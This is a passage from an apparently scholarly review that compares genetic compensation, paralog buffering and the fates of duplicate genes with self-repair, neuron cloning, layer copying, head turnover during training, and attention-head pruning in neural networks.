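5. ILF3 recruits other proteins that increase the transcription of those genes.

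Much of the evidence comes from two related mouse genes, Actg1 and Actg2. Actg2 is more active in cells that destroy faulty Actg1 RNA. Removing ILF3 lowered Actg2's activity in these cells but not in normal ones, and the faulty RNA still decayed, so ILF3 acts after the decay. Introducing a piece of Actg1 RNA only 75 nucleotides (RNA letters) long into normal cells was enough to raise Actg2's activity. Changing a few nucleotides within a stretch that exactly matches Actg2 abolished the effect. How the natural fragments reach the nucleus is less certain, and El-Brolosy and colleagues call the proposed sequence of events a working model.

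Loss of the protein isn't necessary to trigger compensation. The mutant cells in which the team searched for ILF3 had a working copy of Actg1, yet Actg2 was more active than normal. In a separate experiment, Xie, Jakutis and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, used an enzyme to cut Actg1 RNA in cells with no mutation in the gene. Actg2 became more active within 14 hours, although the amount of Actg1 protein hadn't detectably changed.

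According to a rival theory, a protein called Upf3a binds to RNA with a premature stop and activates similar genes whether or not the RNA decays. The RNA in the cutting experiment had no premature stop, so at least one route to the response doesn't require one. However, the DNA around Actg2 became more accessible in cells with permanent mutations but not in cells with cut RNA, so Xie and colleagues allow that the cutting may have produced a similar response rather than the same one.

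It is also unclear how many genes take part in transcriptional adaptation. El-Brolosy's team disabled each of 84 human genes in two ways, by introducing mutations that should make the RNA decay and by blocking transcription. In 754 gene pairs, expression of the second gene rose considerably more after the mutation, as transcriptional adaptation predicts. But in 2,559 pairs it rose more when transcription was blocked, so a difference between the methods doesn't by itself establish transcriptional adaptation. The team retested five of the candidate pairs, involving two of the disabled genes, and confirmed all five.

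### Why the kind of mutation matters

Deleting a whole gene leaves no messenger RNA to decay, so no fragments can activate similar genes. Xie's team found that Actg2 increased far less in cells with almost all of Actg1 deleted than in cells with a premature stop codon in that gene, although both lacked a normal Actg1 gene. The small remaining increase may be a response to the missing protein.

This can make a mutant healthier than an animal in which researchers have only reduced the gene's output. Zebrafish with a premature stop in the gene egfl7 have no obvious defects, but zebrafish develop faulty blood vessels when researchers block production of the protein with molecules that stick to the gene's RNA, a method known as knockdown. This kind of knockdown leaves the RNA largely intact. Related genes became more active only in the mutants, which seems to have protected them.

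The mutants alone might suggest that egfl7 is unimportant, much as single ablations can make a name mover look unimportant. But fish without the egfl7 protein can be healthy or unhealthy depending on what happened to the RNA.

Transcriptional adaptation probably explains little of the yeast evidence. Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, examined 282 wild yeast strains with 2,863 mutations that should cut a protein short, each in a strain that also had a healthy copy of the gene. RNA from the damaged copies was scarcer than expected, which suggests that the cells were destroying it. But the healthy copies were typically about 8% less active than the same gene in other strains, and the paralogs about 6% less active. The healthy copies were more active, by 2.7%, only among the quarter of affected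 genes whose activity varies least between strains.

A healthy copy may leave little need for compensation, so the study can't exclude a stronger response in cells with no working copy. Yeast may also lack the machinery for compensation. It has neither ILF3 nor the proteins that seem to do a similar job in worms, and it tends to destroy faulty RNA progressively from one end, which may leave no usable fragments. Most yeast knockouts delete the whole gene, and Marszałek and colleagues know of only one earlier test of a premature stop in yeast, which also found no compensation.

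### What the components of a network respond to

The table compares the two cellular mechanisms with self-repair.

| | Need-based upregulation | Transcriptional adaptation | Self-repair in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss of a function the cell needs | Decay of messenger RNA | Replacement of a component's output |
| Signal that produces the response | Usually a shortage, sometimes the loss of a repressor | RNA fragments | The altered residual stream |
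| Role of similarity | Paralogs often share functions and regulators | The sequences must match | Resemblance to the ablated component isn't required |
| Speed | Measured only in established strains | Present within 14 hours | Within one pass through the model |
| Completeness | Usually partial | Can hide a mutation's effects | From about a third of the loss to slightly more than all of it |
| Kind of damage | The amount of lost function matters | Deleting the whole gene produces little or no response | The values written in matter |

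Need-based upregulation is the closer match to self-repair in networks. Ablating a head leaves no equivalent of RNA fragments for later heads to detect. If an experimenter sets the head's output to zero, later components receive exactly the same input as if the head had produced zeros itself.

In both yeast and the network, the response also comes from controls that work in the undamaged system. Yeast adjusts its enzymes to its supply of lysine whether or not it has lost a gene, and later heads respond to the name movers on every sentence. TDH2 resembles the neighbouring layers studied by Patrawala and colleagues, which oppose a signal more when it is strong and less when it is weak. But TDH2 performs the same useful reaction throughout, so it is perhaps most like name mover 10.0, a helpful component that contributes more as others weaken. TDH1 is more like a switch, and there is little evidence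 of switches among backup heads.

DeLuna's nutrient test, which supplies the product while the enzyme is still missing, could be adapted to separate the components that take part in self-repair. In the name circuit, the product would be the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues did roughly the opposite by removing only this part from later heads' input. The negative heads respond partly to this product, as Lys20 does to lysine, but most of the backup heads don't seem to. They may be more like Hxk1, if Hxk2 represses the Hxk1 gene independently of processing glucose.

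Another result from Ahmad and colleagues is closer to the nutrient test. Three of their four models had two core neurons that carried the signal for "true" or "false". When the researchers slightly weakened the signal in both neurons, later components responded by more than the sum of their responses to weakening each neuron alone. This is probably because, when only one neuron is weakened, the other still supplies some of the signal and so reduces the response, much as added lysine does.

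Normalisation is roughly comparable to the general activation of glycolysis, because it enlarges every remaining contribution, helpful or not, when the residual stream shrinks. The backup heads respond more selectively. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their original values, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the average change in importance among other heads became negative.

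Similarity plays a different role in each case. Responsive yeast proteins tend to resemble their paralogs in sequence and regulation, but the unrelated glycolysis genes respond without this resemblance. Transcriptional adaptation depends on matching sequences, regardless of what the genes do. In a network, the closest equivalent is the match between the direction in which one component writes and the directions another reads, which partly predicts how strongly the second responds. Unlike the sequence match in transcriptional adaptation, this match does not require the two components to resemble each other.

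Cells also have more opportunity to correct themselves. A shortage of lysine can keep raising the amount of Lys20 until the supply recovers, and yeast's feedback acted even on a normal copy of TDH3's control region. In a transformer, information passes through the layers only once for each predicted token. A later head can't restore the ablated one, and only the remaining layers can correct a response that is too large or too small.

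### Whether the type of ablation has the same importance

The amount of self-repair can change with the method of ablation, just as compensation in mouse cells can depend on whether a mutation deletes a gene or adds a premature stop codon. The two mutations remove the same protein but leave different material in the cell. A true counterpart in a network would be two ablations that remove the same signal but produce different responses.

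A single neuron's output on a given text is one number at each position, so two ablation methods that write the same numbers leave the rest of the model in exactly the same state and cannot trigger different responses. According to the dose account, zero, mean and resample ablation produce different responses because they remove different amounts of the signal or even reverse it. This is more like reducing TDH3 to 50% or 0% of its normal activity, where TDH2 responds to the size of the loss.

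Experiments with other kinds of disturbance support this. Ahmad's team used a learned disturbance that did not use the labels "true" and "false", and the components that had responded to the neuron swap responded again. Gupta and colleagues found compensation after rounding a model's weights. Transcriptional adaptation has a much narrower set of triggers, since deleting a gene or blocking its protein can remove the function and produce almost no response.

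The parallel is more plausible for whole heads. A head writes hundreds of numbers at each position, so two ablations can remove the same information about a name but have different side effects. For example, zero ablation also removes the head's average output, while mean ablation keeps it. Later components may respond to the loss of that average, and normalisation responds to any change in the size of the residual stream.

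Part of self-repair can therefore be a side effect of the ablation method, as transcriptional adaptation is a side effect of some mutations. The two seem otherwise different, because normalisation doesn't act selectively on components similar to the missing one. To test for a more selective response, researchers could ablate the name movers in two ways that remove equal amounts of information about the name, hold the normalisation divisor fixed, and compare how each backup responds. A consistent difference would show that the backups respond to something besides the loss of the name.

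## What becomes of duplicate genes and of copied network parts

Duplicate genes can compensate for each other only while both remain in the genome. *The multiple fates of gene duplications* (Birchler and Yang, 2022) reports that the most common fate is the loss of one copy. Otherwise, one copy may gain a new function, the two may divide the old functions between them, or the organism may come to need the amount of protein that two copies make. Engineers also copy parts of neural networks, mostly to enlarge a model partway through training, and those copies can be checked for the same outcomes.

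### How genomes lose or keep a duplicate

A mutation that disables one of two identical genes does no harm if the other is enough. It can therefore spread by chance until every member of the population carries it. Force, Lynch and colleagues (1999), in *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations*, give the probability that a pair has lost one copy in this way after t generations as roughly

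1 − e^(−2ut),

where u is the rate of disabling mutations per copy and generation. If u is one in a million, the probability is 63% after 500,000 generations and 98% after two million.

Real genomes often keep far more duplicates. Force and colleagues cite fish lineages that still have 30 to 75% of their duplicates 50 to 100 million years after their whole genome doubled. The frog *Xenopus laevis* has kept about half of its duplicates for 30 million years, and maize has kept 72% for 11 million years.

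The classical explanation is that a rare beneficial mutation gives one copy a new function while the other keeps the old one. *Understanding Functional Evolution in Orthologs and Paralogs* gives an example from deep-sea fish, in which duplicated light-sensing proteins became tuned to different light. But Force and colleagues knew of no convincing evidence that most surviving duplicates had gained new functions.

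Dosage explains why some other duplicates survive. Both copies can become less active until neither alone makes enough protein, so the organism needs both. Many proteins also work in groups whose members must be present in the right proportions. Doubling the whole genome doubles every member of a group, so losing one copy afterwards upsets the balance, while duplicating a single member upsets it from the start. This would explain why, as Birchler and Yang describe, genes for regulatory and signalling proteins tend to stay duplicated after a whole-genome duplication but are scarce among small duplications.

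### Two damaged copies that the organism needs

Force and colleagues proposed another route, which requires no beneficial mutation at all. They called it duplication, degeneration and complementation.

Take a gene with two regulatory elements, stretches of DNA that switch it on in particular places. One works in the developing fins and the other in certain nerve cells. After duplication, copies A and B each have both elements. Suppose A loses its fin element. This is harmless, but the organism now depends on B for activity in the fins, so B can no longer afford to lose its fin element or its protein-coding sequence. The next loss has one of two results:

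- If A loses its nerve element or its coding sequence, A is useless and the gene is effectively single again.
- If B loses its nerve element, A works only in nerve cells and B only in fins. The organism then needs both.

The second result is subfunctionalisation, the division of an ancestral gene's functions between its duplicates.

The model gives its probability. Let each regulatory element fail at rate r and each coding sequence at rate c. The first loss must hit an element, which has probability 2r/(c + 2r). The second must hit B's nerve element, which has probability r/(c + 2r). Multiplying them gives

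P = 2r²/(c + 2r)².

P is about 7% if r is 30% of c, and 22% if the rates are equal. With two elements, P can never exceed 50%, because A's remaining element is as likely to fail as B's matching one. P is higher with more elements because the copies can divide the functions in more ways. With five elements, each failing at 30% of the coding rate, P is 30%.

Subfunctionalisation is also fairly quick by evolutionary standards. Force and colleagues calculate that if each element fails about once in 10 million years, the process takes an average of 12.5 million years with two elements and around 4 million or less with more than five.

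Zebrafish have a pair of genes that fits the model. One, eng1, is active in the fin buds, and its duplicate, eng1b, is active in neurons of the hindbrain and spinal cord. Mice and chickens have a single version, active in both the limb buds and the neurons, so the zebrafish genes probably split two functions that a single ancestral gene had. Force and colleagues had not identified the regulatory elements, and they describe the case only as consistent with the model.

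The model assumes that one working copy of each element is enough, so it ignores dosage. *Dosage balance acts as a time-dependent selective barrier to subfunctionalization* adds dosage to the model. After a whole-genome duplication, the need for balance delays subfunctionalisation but makes it more common in the end, because the pair survives for longer. After a smaller duplication, the need for balance makes subfunctionalisation less likely.

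Division is often incomplete as well. With more than five elements, the model predicts that fewer than half will have been divided by the time the organism needs both copies. The rest still exist in duplicate, which may partly explain why yeast paralogs with different jobs can still buffer each other.

### Cloning a neuron

Copying a neuron is simple. Its incoming weights determine its activation, and its outgoing weight determines how much of that activation reaches the next unit. A clone with the same incoming weights always has the same activation. The output therefore stays the same as long as the two outgoing weights add up to the original one. Suppose the original outgoing weight is 2:

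| Outgoing weights | Contribution when the activation is 3 | Contribution when it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one neuron) | 6 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 4.5 + 1.5 = 6 | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |

*Net2Net* (2015) introduced neuron copying as a way to enlarge a trained network. The larger network starts out performing as well as the original and can then continue training. If a neuron has k copies, the method divides its outgoing weights by k. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) gives this rule for whole weight matrices. Gene duplication includes no such adjustment, and two copies of a gene usually make more protein than one.

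After the division, each of the two clones has outgoing weight 1. Ablating one reduces the contribution from 6 to 3, and the other can't respond because it is in the same layer. Ablating both removes 6, which is exactly the sum of the separate losses, so the excess damage is zero. By the test that geneticists use for buffering, two freshly cloned neurons share the work but don't back each other up.

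### Why exact clones stay identical

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss (the measure of error) changes with that weight. For two neurons that feed one output,

y = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + other terms.

Here x is the input, w₁ and w₂ are the incoming weights, a₁ and a₂ the outgoing weights, and φ the function that turns a neuron's weighted input into its activation. If g is the rate at which the loss changes with y, the gradients for neuron j are

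for aⱼ: g φ(wⱼ·x)

for wⱼ: g aⱼ φ′(wⱼ·x) x.

Clones have w₁ = w₂, so the gradients for their outgoing weights are equal, and the gradients for their incoming weights differ only in the factor aⱼ. If the outgoing weights are equal too, every gradient is the same for both neurons. Gradient descent then changes both neurons by the same amount at every step, so they stay identical.

Clones with unequal outgoing weights begin to diverge during training. Suppose g φ′(w·x) x is 0.4 for one of the incoming weights and the learning rate, which scales each step, is 0.1. If both outgoing weights are 1, that incoming weight falls by 0.04 in both clones. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, it falls by 0.06 in the first clone and 0.02 in the second.

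The randomness of ordinary training does not separate the two clones. Each step uses a random batch of examples, but both clones see the same batch and so receive the same random update. The noise has to differ between them, which is why the procedure in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) includes the option of adding a little random noise to the new weights.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove a general version for training in infinitely small steps. If swapping two units never changes the loss, units that start identical stay identical, and units that start different can approach each other but can't become identical in finite time.

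Even an unequal split may not help if the smaller network has finished learning. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) considered a network with one hidden layer whose gradients were all zero. When a neuron in such a network is cloned, the clones' gradients are multiples of the original neuron's, so they are also zero however the outgoing weight is split.

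The effect of a small disturbance depends on the split. In one case that Fukumizu and Amari describe, every split into two positive shares, such as 1 and 1, is a local minimum, where small changes can't lower the loss, while every split with one negative share, such as 3 and −1, is a saddle point, where some small changes can. In another case, the reverse is true. Two enlarged networks can therefore compute exactly the same function even though small changes can improve only one of them.

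### Neurons that become alike without copying

A network can also end up with near-copies of its parts without anyone copying them. Şimşek and colleagues worked out the perfect solutions for a network that has more neurons than it needs. If three neurons are enough and the network has four, the solutions fall into 60 groups. In 24 of them, the spare neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, and in the other 36, two neurons have the same incoming weights.

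They then trained 50 networks with ten hidden neurons each to imitate a network with four, and all 50 succeeded. Each of the 500 neurons either matched one of the original four or became useless, either on its own or as part of a group whose outgoing weights cancelled. The proof that these are the only possible solutions assumes unlimited data and an unusual activation function, so practical networks may have others.

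Noise in training can also make similar neurons more alike, an effect that Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied in *Stochastic Collapse*. When two neurons are already similar, the noise changes the distance between them by random amounts roughly proportional to that distance. Suppose each step multiplies the distance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average distance stays the same, but one step of each kind leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original distance, so over many steps the distance usually shrinks towards zero.

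The loss may push in the other direction. In the simplest, one-dimensional case, the neurons collapse together if

L″ + ½D″ > 0,

where L″ is the curvature of the loss at the point where they are identical and D″ measures how quickly the noise grows as they separate. If L″ is −0.2, separating them would lower the loss. But if D″ is 0.6, the sum is 0.1 and the noise wins. The same reasoning applies to a neuron whose weights shrink to zero.

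Chen and colleagues found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights in two trained image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Higher learning rates, which make the noise stronger, typically left fewer distinct neurons. Batch size had a less regular effect, although in the theory it also controls the noise. Neither model is a transformer, so separate evidence is needed on whether attention heads also become similar during training.

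Mutation does nearly the reverse to duplicate genes, which usually start identical and diverge. One process in genomes, gene conversion, does make duplicates more alike, by overwriting part of one gene with sequence from another. Force and colleagues left neighbouring duplicates out of their discussion partly because of it. But gene conversion copies a sequence, while collapsing neurons never exchange weights.

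### Growing large models by copying

Developers copy parts of a model to enlarge it during training, because starting with a small model and enlarging it later saves computation. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, doubled the width of some layers in a language model with 2.5 billion parameters halfway through its training on 200 billion tokens. Copying neurons kept the output steady at the moment of expansion, but the model ended up with a higher loss than models whose new neurons had random weights. Yu and colleagues attribute the higher loss to the equal gradients that the copies receive.

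Yu and colleagues separate the new neurons from the old ones through the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, which affect each update. If the new neurons start with the old neurons' averages, or if the developer resets the averages for both, the two groups continue to receive equal updates. Yu and colleagues therefore reset the averages only for the new neurons, and they also briefly raised those neurons' learning rate.

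| Model | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Original width throughout | 2.367 |
| Doubled by plain copying | 2.328 |
| Doubled by copying, with the copies treated differently | 2.315 |
| Double width from the start | 2.310 |

The third model closed about 90% of the gap between the narrow and wide models, compared with 69% for plain copying. Perfectly locked clones can't compute anything the original neurons couldn't, so the gain from plain copying may mean the lock was imperfect. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) also concludes that keeping the function intact isn't always the best guide to how well an enlarged language model will learn.

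Copying a whole layer works differently, because the copy comes after the original. Suppose a layer adds half of whatever is in the residual stream. It turns 2 into 3, and a copy placed after it turns 3 into 4.5, so the copy doesn't preserve the function. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) notes that stacking copied layers still works well in practice. The two layers receive different inputs and gradients, and nothing keeps them identical. In *UpLoop* (2026), even the optimiser's averages are the same in both copies at the start, but the layers then train independently.

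*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes enlarging a Korean and English model by duplicating the layers whose output was most similar to their input, then training the enlarged model further. In the example above, such a layer would turn 2 into something like 2.05, so running it twice would do little damage.

In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) grew image transformers from four layers to 24 by copying four layers at a time. In models that learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images, attention alternated across the layers between the whole image and small areas, in a repeating pattern that matched the four-layer blocks. When they extended training from 50,000 steps to 500,000, the copied layers' weights became less similar, but the pattern remained.

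The copies had therefore diverged in their weights while keeping something of their common organisation, a little like paralogs whose sequences differ but whose proteins still do similar chemistry. The experiment doesn't show that they had divided the original layers' work. Skipping many of the later layers disturbed the layers after them less than in models trained at full depth, which could mean that the copies overlapped or simply that each one did less. (Whether a copied layer counts as a replicator is a further question.)

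### Duplicating modules in simulated robots

The clearest case of copies that specialised comes from a much smaller system. In *Duplication of modules facilitates the evolution of functional specialization*, Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues (2000) evolved networks to control a simulated robot that had to pick up objects and drop them outside an arena. Seven sensors fed four outputs, which controlled the left wheel, the right wheel, picking up and releasing.

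Each output was controlled by one or two modules, and each module had two parts. One part set the output, and the other, the selector, competed with the selector of the second module, if there was one, for control of the output. In one version, every output had two modules from the start, with different random weights. In the other, every output started with one module, which a rare mutation could duplicate exactly. The robots evolved for 1,000 generations, and in each generation the best 20 of 100 had five offspring each, with random mutations.

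Calabretta and colleagues then tested whether different modules were in control while the robot looked for an object and while it carried one. They found a significant association in all ten runs with duplicated modules, but in only five with two modules built in from the start. Both versions reached about the same performance, though, so specialisation didn't make the robots better at the task.

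They traced one lineage, chosen because it was especially clear, through the duplication of the left-wheel module:

1. In generation 329 the module was duplicated, which changed nothing in the robot's behaviour.
2. In generation 330 two mutations changed a selector. One module now had control mostly when the robot was carrying an object and the other mostly when it wasn't. Behaviour still didn't change, because both modules gave the same output.
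3. In generation 331 a mutation changed one module's output weights and improved performance. Undoing it, or giving it to the other module as well, made the robot worse.

The second step is harmless because the modules are exact copies. If two modules differ from the start, switching control from one to the other immediately changes what the robot does, usually for the worse.

The sequence resembles subfunctionalisation in that regulation changed first and two modules ended up sharing the work of one. But it ended differently, because the robots needed a beneficial mutation to make both modules necessary, whereas in the model of Force and colleagues harmful mutations alone are enough.

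### Which fates have a counterpart

Of the four fates, only the division of functions has a reasonably direct counterpart, and it comes from evolved networks. In networks trained by gradient descent, copied layers diverge, but these experiments don't show two copies dividing the original's work between them.

The evidence for new functions is indirect. The lower loss in the experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that the extra neurons learned something useful, but it doesn't show whether one copy kept the old function while the other acquired a new one.

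Duplicate genes are usually lost, but no one has shown that the same happens to copied network parts. Neurons whose weights shrink toward zero closely resemble disabled genes, but the ones that Chen and colleagues studied hadn't started as copies. Calabretta's algorithm couldn't delete a module, so its duplicates survived whether or not they were useful.

The effect of gene dosage has a parallel in neural networks, but only in form. Two cloned neurons with halved outgoing weights resemble two duplicate genes that have each become less active, because the full output requires both. But a developer halves the weights on purpose, and an enlarged network keeps its extra neurons even if they contribute nothing. A gene pair has to remain useful to survive, because disabling mutations keep arising and only natural selection removes them.

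## Redundant heads during training and under pruning

Unlike duplicate genes, attention heads don't usually start as copies, yet trained models often contain several heads that do much the same thing. Researchers have studied these heads by comparing checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and by pruning (permanently removing heads from a trained model).

### Heads that change roles during pretraining

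Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked how Pythia models performed four simple tasks, including completing names, over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 raised the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It stopped doing this late in training, just as head 11.0 began to do it more. Performance on the tasks stayed fairly steady.

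The procedure for finding the name also stayed much the same. At each checkpoint, the team identified the heads then acting as name movers or copy-suppression heads. Ablating them did over 70% as much damage as ablating everything that could affect the answer. If the model had switched to a different procedure, this share should have fallen.

In this analysis, a head counted only if it scored above 10% on a test of the relevant behaviour and ablating it lowered the margin. But the curves that show heads swapping roles plot only the behaviour score. A head can score lower and still influence the answer, so there may be less turnover than the curves suggest.

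Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu fed them random tokens in which a pair AB appears and A later returns. A head counted as an induction head if, at the second A, it gave B at least 50 times the attention that an even spread would. Xu then compared the first set of heads to pass this test with the final set:

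overlap = heads in both sets / heads in either set.

The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia 1B, 0.33 in OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. A low overlap can mean that a circuit grew without any head losing its role. In OLMo, the first circuit was a single head and two more joined it, which gives 1/3. In OLMoE, by contrast, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times.

An attention pattern also doesn't show what a head contributes, so Xu ablated the heads that had dropped out of the circuit. In Pythia, removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed but had no measurable effect at the end of training. By then they had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text.

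In OLMoE, head 6.1 no longer passed the induction test, but ablating it still lowered the model's task score, which was only 4 to 5%, by 3.1 points. The head now attended from each token to that token's earlier occurrence, a step that induction depends on. It counted as lost under Xu's test, although it still contributed to the same task. Each model was trained only once, so which heads changed may be due to chance.

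### Agreement heads in eleven training runs

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, avoided part of this problem by assigning roles through interventions. Their task was to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Let G be the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. Each head received two scores:

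necessity = [G − G(head ablated)] / G

sufficiency = [G − G(head swapped)] / [G − G(twin)].

Swapping replaces the head's output with its output on the twin sentence, here "The key to the cabinet". G(twin) is the same log-probability difference measured on the twin. At the end of Pythia 1B's training, G was 3.48 and G(twin) was −3.48. Ablating head 13.7 lowered G to 1.15, a necessity of 67%. Swapping its output lowered G to −1.25, a sufficiency of 68%.

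Yao and colleagues ranked heads by the lower of the two scores in eleven training runs, one of Pythia 1B and ten of a 410-million-parameter Pythia. The models had already learned agreement by step 2,000, but in every run the top three heads at that step differed from the top three at step 143,000. The table shows the main heads in Pythia 1B.

| Training step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
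| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The top-three comparison overstates the turnover. In Pythia 1B, the third-ranked head scored only 7% at step 2,000 and 6% at the end, so a trivial change in scores could alter the list. The leading head stayed the same in four of the ten smaller runs and changed in six, two of which had sudden spikes in training loss. Excluding those two, it changed in four of eight runs.

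The change from head 15.7 to head 13.7 seems real. Self-repair can make a head look less important than it is, but head 15.7 is in the last layer of a Pythia model, so only the final normalisation could compensate if it were removed. Many of the neurons that supplied or used the number signal also shifted from head 15.7's route to head 13.7's.

Turnover may be greater for narrower functions. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, traced which components of OLMo-7B contributed to factual answers during training. For heads specific to particular answers, the overlap between a checkpoint at 838 billion tokens and the final model at 2.7 trillion was only 0.2. However, two classification rules make membership in this category less stable. Contributing to the answer of a single fact could be enough to include a head, and a head left the category if it began to contribute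 more broadly, even if it still helped with the original fact.

### Takeover or coincidence

When one head declines as another rises, the two changes may have separate causes, so researchers need to intervene during training to find out whether one head takes over from the other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The model received two labeled images, then a third from the same class as one of them, and had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to use the ones given earlier in the same sequence.

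Several heads in the second layer became induction heads. Ablating the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and ablating any other had almost no effect. Accuracy was about 98% with Head 3 alone and with the other seven heads alone.

These heads are redundant, but they are all in the same layer, so removing one can't change the output of the others. Their contributions add up to more than the model needs for a correct answer, and accuracy barely changes until much of that surplus is gone.

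Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same random weights once for each of the eight second-layer heads, with the other seven disabled throughout. Each head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, though more slowly than all eight together. A head that contributes little in the full model may therefore be able to do the whole task alone.

Head 3 also learned fastest alone, which may be why it became the strongest in the full model. Yet Head 1, the second strongest in the full model, was the third slowest alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3's presence helped Head 1 learn sooner. If so, the heads affect one another's development, and the eight didn't come to share a function just by each learning it separately.

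The researchers also forced first-layer heads to attend to the previous token throughout training. Learning hardly changed when they forced one head, but slowed severely when they forced all eight, probably because some of those heads normally help copy the label. So the first-layer heads are not all interchangeable.

None of this directly tests a late takeover like the one in Pythia 1B. An experimenter could do so by holding head 15.7 at its early behaviour, continuing training, and checking whether 13.7 still became dominant. If it did, the decline of 15.7 could not have caused the takeover. Yao and colleagues do not explain the change. Tigges and colleagues call self-repair a plausible contributor to stable performance but leave the question open.

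### Pruning and the order of removal

Researchers noticed redundant heads well before they described self-repair. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads one at a time in an English–French translation model with a baseline score of 36 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads significantly changed the score when removed, and in four of those cases the score improved.

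When the team removed heads from the whole model together, it could prune only about 20% before quality noticeably fell, so the earlier results don't show that almost all the heads are useless. In BERT, a language model from 2018, the limit was about 40%. Beyond these limits, performance dropped sharply.

The one-at-a-time ranking can mislead. Suppose heads A and B can each supply an entire 2-logit margin, and head C adds another 0.1.

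| Heads removed | Remaining margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| A | 2.1 |
| B | 2.1 |
| C | 2.0 |
| A and C | 2.0 |
| A and B | 0.1 |

Removing A or B alone does not reduce the margin, so the ranking puts both ahead of C for pruning, but removing both eliminates nearly all of it. If the researcher measures again after removing A, B's importance has risen from 0 to 2 and C becomes the better head to prune next, so B is kept only because A was removed first.

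Michel and colleagues compared the one-at-a-time ranking with a gradient score. If ξ is a multiplier on a head's output, equal to 1 in the intact model, and L is the loss, the score is

importance = average of |∂L/∂ξ|.

Pruning by this score preserved performance better. The score uses absolute values so that examples where a head helps don't cancel out examples where it harms. But Gong and colleagues proved that a perfect backup head has zero gradient while the main heads work, so the score would still miss it.

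Some heads whose removal improves the output, such as the negative heads in GPT-2 small, also reduce the damage from losing other heads. A pruning method that removes them first could therefore make later cuts more damaging.

Measuring importance again after each removal helps. Yao and colleagues did this when they reduced a set of 21 neurons to 18, because two neurons might interact. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared single and joint ablations in a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia 1B. They found that interactions between components tracked a measure of how the model's predictions change when both components' weights move slightly. This measure might help identify pairs worth ablating together.

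### Pruning with further training

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned heads while continuing to train the model. They multiplied each head's output by a gate that could close completely, and added a penalty for open gates:

training objective = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates.

A larger λ closes more gates. In an English–Russian model, the team removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads, which lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. In another model, trained on film subtitles, keeping 4 of the 48 heads was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

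This is far better than the result Michel's team got without further training, where pruning 80% of the encoder's self-attention heads cut BLEU from 36 to about 30. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but continued training probably explains much of the gap. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, the part that produces the translation, so that the pruned heads' functions could not move there. The remaining encoder heads could still change and take over those functions, so the 38 removed heads weren't necessarily idle in the original model.

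Pruning removed the specialised heads last. Some attended to neighbouring words, others to grammatically related words, and one to the rarest words in a sentence. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had heads for every function the team had identified. Voita's results show that the heads for neighbouring words were among the most important in this experiment, although Kadem and Zheng describe them as among the least important.

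Extra heads also seem to help during training even if the finished model can do without them. In preliminary tests, a fully trained model that was then pruned scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU higher than one trained from scratch with the same small number of heads. This fits the slower learning that Singh and colleagues saw when only one head was active.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) offers a theoretical account of when pruning should be safe. It attributes performance mainly to the total size of the vectors that heads use to match positions. Dividing this total among more heads reduces interference between the relations they represent, but heads that are too small can't represent those relations properly. The theory therefore predicts that heads will specialise and that pruning will be safe only within a limited range.

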